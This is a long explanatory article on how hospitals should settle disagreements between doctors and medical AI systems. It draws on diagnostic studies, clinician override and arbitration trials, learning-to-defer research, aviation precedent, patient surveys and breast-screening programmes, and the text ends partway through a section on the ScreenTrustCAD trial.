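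The newest model in these comparisons is OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues first reported its results in a 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, and *Science* published the study in April 2026. The study included 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, o1 gave the correct or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases at triage, when the least information was available, compared with 55.3% and 50% for two physicians.

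o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, compared with 42 and 38 for the physicians, so the gap is large but the sample is small. The result supports the claim that AI can be better at diagnosis from written notes. But the comparison had no group in which physicians could overrule o1, so it doesn't show whether a veto would have raised or lowered o1's 67.1% accuracy. o1 got about a third of these cases wrong, so physicians who used a veto well could have corrected many errors.

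GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current models are far more capable. That probably strengthens the case for AI alone on written cases like these, because when the AI makes fewer errors, a veto has fewer to correct, and it takes fewer wrongful reversals to cancel the benefit. But doctors also use AI more now, so they may be better at getting good answers from it and recognising bad ones. An AMA survey in March 2026, cited by Southwick, found that 81% of doctors use AI in their work, twice as many as in 2023.

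### Patients who haven't been written up

Somebody has already selected the facts in a written case. Robert Wachter, the UCSF doctor who described the antibiotic overdose, accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it has such a summary, and that doctors may then get in the way. He disagrees with Emanuel about what happens without the summary, and about the other things that doctors do for patients. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler that goes through the evidence.

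Wachter cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed cases much less accurately from laypeople's descriptions than from the written cases. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing somebody else's symptoms. One layperson turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a "bad headache", a mistake the patient wouldn't have made. The objection is reasonable, though real patients also leave out important facts. In another study that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite, expert physicians rated a Google system better than doctors at questioning patients, but the patients were actors.

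The best evidence against an expert's veto is a study by Zeltzer of 461 virtual visits by real patients. An AI system questioned the patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician who had access to the recommendation then saw the patient and decided what to do. In this nearly direct test of the veto, reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians' decisions.

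Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists several limits to the study. The patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary. The reviewers were not blinded, so they could have favoured one side. The AI wasn't confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists outperformed an AI in cases where it was uncertain. A clinic that used this system alone would still need a doctor for about one patient in five, and the study can't show how much better the doctor would do with those patients.

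Emanuel and Baker-Butler also point out that doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. That is a good reason to want help from AI, but it is little evidence on whether a doctor's veto improves the results, because a doctor who often misdiagnoses patients on her own might still catch a third of the AI's mistakes and rarely reverse a correct answer.

A higher-rated recommendation may not leave patients better off. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA article, Ranji argues that hospitals have often improved a measurable step in care without improving patients' health. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which the AI tool improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not clearly improve outcomes. That trial can't show whether a veto improves on the AI alone, because no patient received care from the AI alone. But Ranji's objection also applies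 to keeping the veto. If fewer errors in diagnoses and treatment plans don't reliably help patients, a hospital that keeps the veto needs outcome data to justify it too.

The cardiologist Eric Topol similarly complained that the JAMA article's studies weren't based on real-world medicine. Emanuel concedes that only a few were. He told Southwick that unresolved questions about regulation, liability and payment are holding back the trials that would supply the evidence.

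### How many of the AI's errors clinicians catch

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two trials that deliberately gave clinicians bad advice. In the Lahore trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers, followed by six written cases. For half of the physicians, three of the AI's six suggestions contained planted errors. One suggested the wrong nerve disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never received. Physicians with the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the bad advice lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 23 percentage points.

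The other trial, led by Sarah Jabbour, tested 457 US clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from its unaided level. Showing the clinicians which areas of the X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

These results suggest that even clinicians with training catch well below 100% of the AI's errors. They don't show that a veto does harm, because any error a clinician catches is an improvement on the AI alone. To find out whether the veto is worthwhile, researchers would also have to count how often clinicians reverse good advice, which trials of planted errors aren't designed to measure.

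In *Clinician in the loop* (The BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues doubt that busy clinicians can reliably correct a complex AI system while caring for patients. They describe a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst when the AI flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she could be liable if the AI turns out to be right. These pressures would discourage good overrides as well as bad ones, so both the catch rate and the wrongful-reversal rate would fall.

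The BMJ and JAMA articles therefore agree that a doctor is an unreliable safeguard, but they draw different lessons. Emanuel and his co-authors want hospitals to prepare for AI that works alone, while Toro-Tobon and colleagues complain that developers are passing responsibility for safety to doctors. A low rate of catching the AI's errors is consistent with either position. It makes the veto less valuable, but it also means that software with frequent or dangerous errors isn't safe just because a doctor can overrule it.

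The catch rate may also fall as AI gets better. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely makes mistakes. If the AI's error rate fell from 10% to 2% and the catch rate fell from 40% to 20%, the highest acceptable rate of wrongful reversals would drop from 4.4% to 0.4%. But clinicians who trust the system more would also override it less, so the actual rate of wrongful reversals could fall too.

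### Experts whose veto is worth keeping

An average can hide large differences between experts. In some US courts, judges see an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial and can overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied these overrides and found that only a minority of judges did better than the algorithm.

Bail decisions are hard to evaluate for the same reason as treatment decisions. If a judge overrules the algorithm and jails a defendant, nobody can see whether that person would have come back for trial. Judges also work under different pressures from doctors and with different information, so we can't infer the share of doctors who would beat an algorithm from the share of judges who do. The study does show that experts can do worse than the algorithm on average even when some of them improve on it with their overrides.

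Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. Dr. A catches half of them and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct answers, which leaves about 35 errors. Dr. B catches a fifth and wrongly reverses 4%, which leaves 78. They average about 56 errors, compared with 50 for the AI alone, so a hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the veto does slight harm. Removing the veto from both doctors would prevent 28 errors in Dr. B's cases but add about 15 in Dr. A's.

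It's hard to guess which experts are like Dr. A. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither a radiologist's experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted whether they benefited from its advice, but radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. The surest method is to check whether each person's overrides turn out to be right, but overrides accumulate slowly. Over 1,000 cases, Dr. A would override the AI only about 35 times and be right in 25 of them, while Dr. B would override it 48 times and be right in ten.

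## Choosing who has the final word

A hospital has to choose a rule for disagreements long before it knows which of its doctors override the AI well. The usual choice is to let the doctor decide, but there are at least five others:

| Who has the final word | When it fits | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | She knows things about the patient that the AI doesn't | The correct AI answers that she rejects | She overrides an AI that is better than she is |
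| The AI, unless the expert appeals | The AI is clearly more accurate, and an appeal can be heard in time | A senior colleague on call | Experts stop checking, so nobody appeals |
| Whichever side wants more tests | A miss is far worse than an unnecessary test | Tests for healthy patients | False alarms pile up and staff ignore them |
| Another clinician | The case is hard and can wait | The colleague's time | The colleague makes the same mistake |
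| Whichever side does better on that type of case | The hospital has good data on both | Collecting the data, again after each update | The AI or the patients change and the assignments don't |
| The patient | All the options are reasonable but carry different risks | Time to explain them | The patient is too ill to choose or misunderstands the risks |

Letting either the doctor or the AI order more tests can catch more disease, but it can also mean following up many more healthy patients. In the earlier example of a disease that 1% of patients have, the doctor alone would follow up 3,820 of 100,000 patients and catch 850 of the 1,000 who are sick. If the AI could also trigger a follow-up, the hospital would follow up 8,757 patients and catch 985 of the sick ones. The extra follow-ups are worthwhile if they mean a second look at a scan, but probably not if they mean surgery.

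An expert who can appeal an AI's decision but not veto it has to persuade someone else to reverse it. That should discourage careless overrides, but it would also discourage some good ones, especially at night, when other staff are harder to reach.

### Deferring to the AI

Philosophers have argued for several of these rules. Pozzi and colleagues test them on the imaginary case described earlier, in which the AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinner for a small lung clot and Dr. Parker prefers close monitoring because the patient is prone to bleeding. The imaginary system performs about as well as clinicians and has been in routine use for more than five years.

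Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that a doctor's duty to believe what the evidence supports requires her to accept the verdict of a superior AI system. They worried that this would conflict with patient-centred medicine. They allowed that a doctor's practical know-how might excuse her from following the AI, but Pozzi and colleagues point out that she would still have to justify the exception.

Grote and Berens made a milder case for deference in 2020. They imagined a dermatologist and an AI system that disagree about a skin lesion and are about equally confident. They wrote that deferring to the system "would seem like a reasonable choice", since it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they thought the dermatologist would find it hard to decide how much weight to give the system without knowing how it reached its answer.

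If the doctor knows only that the AI is more accurate than she is, she is more likely to be right if she defers to it. In the earlier example, where the two made mistakes independently, the AI was right in 68% of disagreements. But Grote and Berens's reason for deferring is weaker than it looks, because software that learns from several experts also learns the mistakes they share, and the dermatologist may have picked up the same mistakes in her training.

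Deference is harder to defend in Dr. Parker's case. The AI recommends the full dose because similar patients did best on it, but deciding which patients did best requires judging how bad a bleed is compared with a clot. Dr. Parker also knows that this patient is stable and fears bleeding. She could reasonably defer to an accurate system about whether there is a clot and still reject its advice about the dose.

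### Overruling the AI

Many official guidelines take the opposite view and require that a person can overrule the AI. Pozzi and colleagues quote several, including guidance from the World Health Organization, and complain that these guidelines don't explain when overruling is appropriate. They illustrate the danger of wrongly overruling a machine with a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied cases in which wrongly overruling medical AI harmed patients.

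One argument for the doctor's authority rests on responsibility rather than accuracy. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that only the clinician can determine what should be done, because an AI system has no consciousness or moral understanding and so can't bear responsibility. A cardiologist interviewed by Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026), in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, said that if strict rules dictated what to do at each score, the cardiologist would not be free to decide and would no longer be responsible.

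These arguments show that a person or institution should answer for the decision, but not that a doctor has to make it separately for each patient. Doctors already act on laboratory results that they can't check, and the hospital answers for its choice of laboratory. It could likewise answer for a rule that staff follow an AI system's reading of a certain kind of scan. The cardiologist is right that responsibility would then shift, so a hospital that removes the doctor's discretion shouldn't keep treating her as the one who decided.

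### Asking a second doctor

In 2022, Kempt and Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement" that requires a second physician's opinion when an AI system's diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. They argued that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility as equals, but a doctor and an AI system can't.

Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion could delay treatment for a lung clot, which has to start promptly. The objection is strong for a patient who is collapsing. But their own patient is stable, Dr. Parker's plan is to wait and watch anyway, and a phone call to a colleague takes minutes. Their other objection is better. The second doctor might suggest a third treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots, and then the hospital would have three opinions and still no rule for choosing among them. A second opinion works better on a yes-or-no question, where the colleague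 has to side with somebody. (Breast screening has tested this on a large scale, as the next section describes.)

Jongsma and Sand replied to Kempt and Nagel in 2022 that the burden of proof should be symmetrical. A doctor and an AI system that agree can both be wrong, so it seems arbitrary to demand a justification only when they differ. The skin cancer data support their premise, since nearly half of the doctors' errors occurred in cases where the doctor and the AI had initially agreed. But agreements were twice as common as disagreements, and the doctor ended up wrong in only 19% of them, compared with 44% of disagreements. A reviewer with limited time would therefore find errors more than twice as quickly by starting with the disagreements. A hospital could send every disagreement to a colleague, plus a small random sample of agreements.

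Some clinicians already use AI as a second opinion. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting melanoma, found that some highly experienced clinicians consulted it when they were still unsure after examining a patient. They differed on whether it was more like an expert, a peer or a less expert colleague. Consulting AI only when unsure saves time, but it can't catch the mistakes that clinicians make confidently.

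### Deciding by the kind of disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues argue that hospitals shouldn't have a standard protocol for all disagreements between doctors and AI. In their view, the right response depends on whether the doctor and the AI have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or differ about what matters to the patient. The doctor might look for more evidence, repeat a test, change the dose or refer the patient to a specialist.

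This approach works well for Dr. Parker. If the AI didn't have the patient's history of bleeding, she can enter it and see whether the recommendation changes. If both have the same facts but the research is mixed, a colleague who specialises in clots could help. If the choice depends on whether a bleed or another clot would be worse, she should explain both options and ask the patient. Pozzi and colleagues add that she may have to tell the patient about the AI's recommendation as well as her own.

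But somebody has to decide what kind of disagreement it is, and that will usually be the doctor. If she can keep control of a decision by calling it a matter of values, she may do so even when she has misread the scan. In a hospital without a protocol, whoever is at the bedside decides in practice. It would be better to have a short protocol under which staff first establish what the disagreement is about, and a named person decides if time runs out.

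### How authority affects effort

How much a doctor knows can depend on who has the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows that if the AI usually decides, the expert has less reason to find things out, because her work will rarely change the outcome. The philosophical arguments mostly treat the doctor's knowledge as fixed, which can therefore be a mistake.

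In their model, an organisation wants the best option for each case. In a hospital, the AI would identify that option with probability *E*. The doctor works out what her options are worth with probability *e*, which depends on how hard she works. She then picks her own favourite, which might be quicker or safer for her, and which is worth a fraction *α* of the best option. If neither finds anything, nobody gains anything. Counting the best option as 1, the average value is

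- *eα* + (1 − *e*)*E* if the doctor decides, because the AI's answer counts only when she has none
- *E* + (1 − *E*)*eα* if the AI decides, because her answer counts only when the AI has none.

Suppose the AI finds the best option for 60 patients in 100, and the doctor's favourite is worth 90% as much. If the doctor has authority, she works hard enough to find her favourite for 56% of patients. If the AI has authority, she finds it for only 32%. (The numbers are invented, but they fit the model's equations for effort.) The total value for 100 patients is 56 × 0.9 + 44 × 0.6 = 76.8 with the doctor in charge and 60 + 40 × 0.32 × 0.9 = 71.5 with the AI in charge. The AI's authority would have produced 80.2 if she had kept working as hard, so the doctor's authority gives the better result here only because she works less without it.

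In this example, an AI that finds the best option at least 90% of the time should have the final say, no matter how hard the doctor would work. Below that point, the model strangely implies that an organisation may do better with a deliberately weaker AI, or even a biased one, because people work harder when they can't rely on it. A hospital could hardly justify that choice to a patient whose clot the weakened AI missed.

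Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured effort in an experiment outside medicine. They paid about 3,500 members of the public to judge whether statements were true, with web searches allowed. Participants sometimes also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when that estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

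The lost effort did little harm overall. Seeing the AI's estimates made participants' own information only about 0.1 percentage points less accurate on average, though the drop was 2.7 points for statements that the AI considered very likely to be false. This is only partly reassuring for hospitals, because participants made the final decision whether or not they saw the AI's estimate. The comparison therefore shows how advice affects effort, but not how losing authority affects it. It also can't show how years of leaving decisions to software would affect doctors' skills.

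### Assigning cases in advance

The same experiment tested a rule for dividing up the work. Let *x* be the AI's estimate that a statement is true. If the estimates are reliable, the AI alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers measured how often people were right at each value of *x*, and gave them the statements on which they did better than the AI. These were the ones where *x* was between about 33% and 69%. The results were:

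| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than giving either all of them, and showing people the AI's estimates for the cases assigned to them made almost no difference. The result for radiologists in the previous section was similar, but that was because they gave the AI too little weight, whereas members of the public were overconfident in their own judgement.

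The best division of decisions between people and AI can change quickly as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people should decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Having people decide those statements would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. Even that gain may be overstated, because the researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12.

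A hospital that copied this method would need to check that the AI's estimates are reliable for its own patients. It would also need to choose different cut-offs if a missed disease is worse than a false alarm, since the experiment counted all errors equally.

Software can also learn the division from data, an approach that computer scientists call learning to defer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. The developer collects past cases with the AI's answer, the expert's answer and the truth. A second program then learns to predict which of the two is more likely to be wrong about a new case. It hands the case to the expert if

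P(AI is wrong) − P(expert is wrong) > cost of the expert's time,

where the cost is measured in errors. If the AI has an 8% chance of being wrong, the expert has a 5% chance, and the hospital would accept one extra error to save her from reading 100 scans, the difference of 3% exceeds the cost of 1% and she gets the case.

In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested a program that could leave each question to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist with the AI's advice. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI advice. The program reached 97.5% accuracy and sent 38% of the cases to radiologists. The most accurate fixed arrangement, in which a radiologist with AI advice decided every case, reached 92.3%.

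There are reasons to doubt this impressive gain. The program did just as well when it was given only the name of the abnormality in question and no information about the image. In effect, it had learned a fixed list of who should check for each of 14 abnormalities. Yet when it could choose only between the AI and a radiologist working without advice, it did no better than the AI alone. It would be surprising if a third option, hardly more accurate than the other two, added five percentage points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the simpler version failed because the dataset was small. They also merged the radiologists' readings into a single imaginary expert, so the study can't show which real radiologist should get which case.

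On two larger datasets, the simpler version did beat both the AI and the radiologists, and the version with advice did better still. But for these datasets the researchers simulated both the AI's answers and the advised radiologists' answers, so the results are weaker evidence about how real radiologists would respond to advice.

The division should also depend on how much information the person and the AI share. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who double-counts the evidence she shares with the AI, as the radiologists did. If they share most of their information, the AI should work alone as soon as it is better than she is. With less overlap, it has to be better by some margin. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would always add something. This suggests that hospitals should hand over the reading of scans to AI, since both sides look at the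 same image, before they hand over decisions that depend on examining the patient.

### Why pilots follow the software

Aviation has a clear rule in favour of the machine. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision is imminent. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. The system told the passenger jet's crew to climb, but the air traffic controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The cargo jet's crew followed its system's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

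The rules had been unclear about which instruction took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets flight standards, then clarified that pilots must follow the system even if the controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an instruction from the system, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the danger has passed.

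Hospitals lack most of the conditions that make it a good rule for pilots to follow their collision-avoidance system. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends, and a crew that ignores its instruction can undo the benefit of the other crew following theirs. Nothing comparable happens when a radiologist rejects a flag on a scan. The system also has more current information about the other aircraft than the controller does, while a doctor often has information that the software lacks. Everyone on board wants to avoid a collision, so there are no preferences to weigh. A false alarm usually causes only a brief change of height, whereas a full dose of blood thinner given because of a false alarm can cause a fatal bleed.

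Hospitals sometimes face the same time pressure as pilots, who have only seconds to respond and no time for a second opinion. The closest medical equivalent is probably an automated defibrillator. It analyses the heart's rhythm and determines whether a shock is appropriate, and rescuers follow its instructions because arguing would waste time the patient doesn't have. Dr. Parker's situation is different because she has time to talk to her patient.

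### What patients and students prefer

When researchers have asked directly, most people have sided with the doctor. For *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* (2021), Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues surveyed 229 patients due for scans at a hospital in Cologne in early 2020. If the physician and the AI disagreed about a diagnosis, 66.8% would follow the physician and 2.6% the AI. Another 24.5% were undecided, and the rest didn't answer. The study's summary reports that 96.2% preferred the physician, but that figure excludes everyone who didn't choose a side.

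The same patients rated AI better than physicians at planning treatment according to the latest science. But of those who chose a side in a disagreement about treatment, 95% chose the physician. They may have cared about more than scientific knowledge, or doubted that the AI would be right about them in particular.

Medical students had similar views. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 844 students in Munich in 2019 about a disagreement between a physician and an AI over treatment. Students could agree with more than one answer. Although the question described the AI as well tested and accurate, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail, 8.4% that the AI's should, and about 30% that the patient should choose. The students were in their first days of medical school, so their answers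 reflect what they expected of doctors more than experience of working with AI. *Exploring Filipino Medical Students’ Attitudes and Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, a much smaller survey, found that 17 students put the doctor's opinion first, three the patient's choice and none the AI's.

These surveys predate ChatGPT or had very few participants, and the larger ones didn't give people figures for how accurate the doctor and the AI were. A newer experiment did describe the AI's performance. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine they had a rash and to choose between pairs of clinic visits, all of which used AI. People were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Compared with AI that was worse than a general practitioner,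 AI that was as good as one made them 19 points more likely to choose a visit, and AI that was better than a specialist made them 33 points more likely.

So people seem to care about accuracy when they know about it. But the experiment didn't measure who people think should have the final say in a disagreement, and someone who wants a clinician in the room may not want her to overrule a system that performs better than a specialist. The size of the performance effect also depends on the baseline. Few patients would want AI that is worse than their own doctor, so almost any alternative would look attractive by comparison.

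Interviews by Drogt and colleagues suggest that patients may care whether it is the doctor or the AI that favors more testing. In 2020 and 2021, the researchers interviewed 20 heart patients and 11 cardiologists in the Netherlands about software that rules out coronary artery disease so that patients can avoid a scan. Half of the patients and seven of the cardiologists worried that people with symptoms would want the scan anyway. One patient thought it would be unwise to skip a test that the doctor considered necessary just because the algorithm indicated otherwise. This view supports letting doctors add tests that the AI indicates are unnecessary, but not letting them cancel tests that it recommends.

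## Sending disagreements to further readers: breast screening

Breast screening programmes already had a procedure for disagreements between two people when AI arrived. In the UK, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. It then works like this:

1. Two trained readers look at each mammogram and decide whether the woman should come back for more tests (a recall).
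2. If neither wants a recall, she gets a normal result.
3. If they disagree, further readers look at the images and decide. This step is arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall.

AI can replace the second reader. Human arbitrators then make the final decision when the AI and the first reader disagree.

### Replacing the second reader

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. Most dated from 2016, so the researchers could check who had developed cancer within 39 months. After exclusions, mainly for images that the AI couldn't process, 45,602 women remained, 723 of whom had cancer.

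The researchers put each case through two versions of the process. The human arm used the decisions of the two original readers. The AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the output of a system from Google, whose staff were among the researchers. Then 22 accredited readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. They could see the first-round decisions, any areas the AI had marked, and the woman's previous mammogram if she had one.

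| Share with the right decision | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
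| Women without cancer (44,879) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

In the "before" columns, a woman counts as recalled if either reader flagged her. The 100% in the first row is true by definition, because a cancer could be found at that screening only if one of the original readers had flagged it. The overall sensitivity of about 50% looks poor because half of the cancers were found later, and some of those may not have been visible at the screening.

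After arbitration, the AI arm was non-inferior to the human arm, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, here five percentage points. Its sensitivity and specificity were both slightly higher, though the differences could be due to chance.

The AI halved the number of first-round readings but increased arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. If an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, total reading time would fall by about a third by these counts, though Warren and colleagues report 40%. The increase in arbitrations depended heavily on local rules. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, but by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall.

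Arbitration in the AI arm raised specificity by 8.6 percentage points, which spared about 3,860 women without cancer an unnecessary recall. It also lowered sensitivity by 16.2 points, so about 117 fewer women with cancer were recalled. It therefore prevented 33 unnecessary recalls for every recall of a woman with cancer that it prevented. By the threshold explained earlier, arbitration is worthwhile unless losing a chance to find a cancer is more than 33 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

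Many women might think a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary recall, since a recall usually means more imaging and some anxious days, while a cancer found three years late can kill. But recalling everyone whom either the first reader or the AI flagged would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 12.6%, in a country already 30% short of radiologists. And in some of the 117 cases, a recall wouldn't have led to a diagnosis.

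### The cancers that arbitrators dismissed

The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 cancers, and the first reader alone had flagged the other 24. The original readers had found 13 of the 93 at the time, so those cancers were detectable and the arbitrators were wrong to dismiss them. The other 80 are harder to judge because they were found between screenings or at the next one.

The AI was sometimes right that a woman had cancer but wrong about where it was. Specialists had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases. Of these, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 and the right place in 44, though in 20 of those 44 it had also marked harmless areas. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had located only one. If the AI marks a harmless spot in the left breast and the tumour is in the right, further tests on that spot may well miss the tumour. An arbitrator who looks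 at the mark and sees nothing wrong has read the image correctly, even though the study counts her decision as a missed cancer.

The arbitrators also had information the AI lacked. About 75% of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, which this AI doesn't process. In about two-thirds of those cases, the arbitrators said the earlier images had changed their decision. Dismissing a spot that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually sensible, but here it led them to dismiss real cancers.

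The companion NHS study also suggests that earlier images affect how the AI compares with human readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared the same AI with human readers on mammograms from 115,973 women. Among women attending for the first time, who had no earlier images, the AI would have recalled 7.1%, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and it found at least as many cancers. Among women who had attended before, the AI would have recalled more than the human readers did. A screening service that wants to give AI flags more weight could therefore start with first mammograms.

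Some of the dismissals look worse in hindsight than they were. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists to re-examine 119 mammograms from women whose cancer was found before their next screening. The radiologists still saw no sign of cancer in 82 of them. In a smaller review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists judged that 19 of 46 such mammograms were truly negative. This only partly excuses the arbitrators, because an AI system may detect patterns that radiologists can't see even when they know the answer.

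Judging by the published figures, for cancers that the original readers hadn't found, the arbitrators seem to have been no better than chance at telling the AI's correct flags from its false ones. They dismissed 80 of its roughly 105 flags on cancers that surfaced later (76%) and 2,307 of its 3,124 false flags (74%). They were very good at recognising the more visible cancers, dismissing only 13 of the roughly 330 that the AI had flagged.

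Most of the arbitrators' decisions were still defensible. When they dismissed an AI flag, the woman remained free of cancer throughout follow-up 96% of the time. But they also dismissed most of the extra cancers the AI had flagged. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 124 of the cancers that surfaced later, compared with 51 in the human arm. After arbitration, 31 remained flagged in the AI arm and 21 in the human arm.

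Part of the problem is that the arbitrators had only two options, to recall the woman now or to wait three years until her next screening. Of the women whose AI flags they dismissed, about 3.4% had a cancer that was found later, roughly four times the rate among all women with no cancer found at that screening. That risk may be too low to justify an immediate recall but high enough to justify another mammogram after a year. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up and additional imaging as possibilities. A trial would have to show whether either helps, but both seem more promising than asking arbitrators to examine the same image more carefully.

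### Estimates that leave out the arbitrators

Kelly and colleagues also estimated that replacing the second reader with AI would raise cancer detection by 18% to 20%, but nobody reread the disputed cases. When people did arbitrate, in Warren and colleagues' study, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, which could be chance. Hospitals should therefore be sceptical of any forecast that assumes arbitrators will accept the AI's correct flags.

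The number of disagreements also depends on how sensitive the hospital makes the AI. Kelly and colleagues ran the system silently at 12 screening sites in 2023 and 2024, with a threshold based on images from about 2016. It initially flagged 11% to 12% of women, compared with 4% to 5% for the first human readers. Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the reason. In real use, the system would have sent far more cases to arbitration than planned. After two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the share of women the AI flagged fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other.

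The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that AI lowered recall rates in some programmes and raised them in others. It attributes the difference to the threshold and the method of arbitration, not the algorithm.

### Adding AI without removing a reader

A hospital can also keep both human readers and use AI only to pick out cases for another look after they have decided not to recall the woman. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this approach in Aberdeen, the GEMINI study. Two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women as usual, with a third settling any disagreement, and none of them could see the AI's output. The AI then flagged 1,345 women they had decided not to recall. Two or three senior readers reviewed each of these cases, recalled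 55 of the women and found 11 cancers.

Finding each extra cancer took an average of 122 reviews and four unnecessary recalls. That looks worthwhile, especially since 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. Human arbitrators had already considered and dismissed four of the 11 cancers. A stricter threshold would have cut the reviews to 896 and missed only one of the 11.

The reviewers dismissed 1,290 flags, more than half of them because nothing had changed since the previous mammogram. The three-year follow-up isn't available yet, so nobody knows how many of those women had cancer, but judging by what happened in London, at least one probably did.

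The extra work yielded less in Germany. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added AI to normal double reading for 15,356 women. The panel that settles doubtful cases discussed 2,264 women instead of 1,403 and recalled 838 instead of 689. This found ten more cancers, with about 86 extra discussions and 14 unnecessary recalls for each.

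All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type with a relatively good outlook. The AI missed 13 cancers that the human readers caught, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to compare the types of cancer each side finds as well as the number.

### Whether arbitrators treat AI and colleagues alike

Arbitrators seem to be harder to persuade when the flag comes from an AI system. In a Swedish study of 54,991 women, two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram, and a panel discussed any that one of them had flagged. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, report what the panels did when only one reader had raised a concern:

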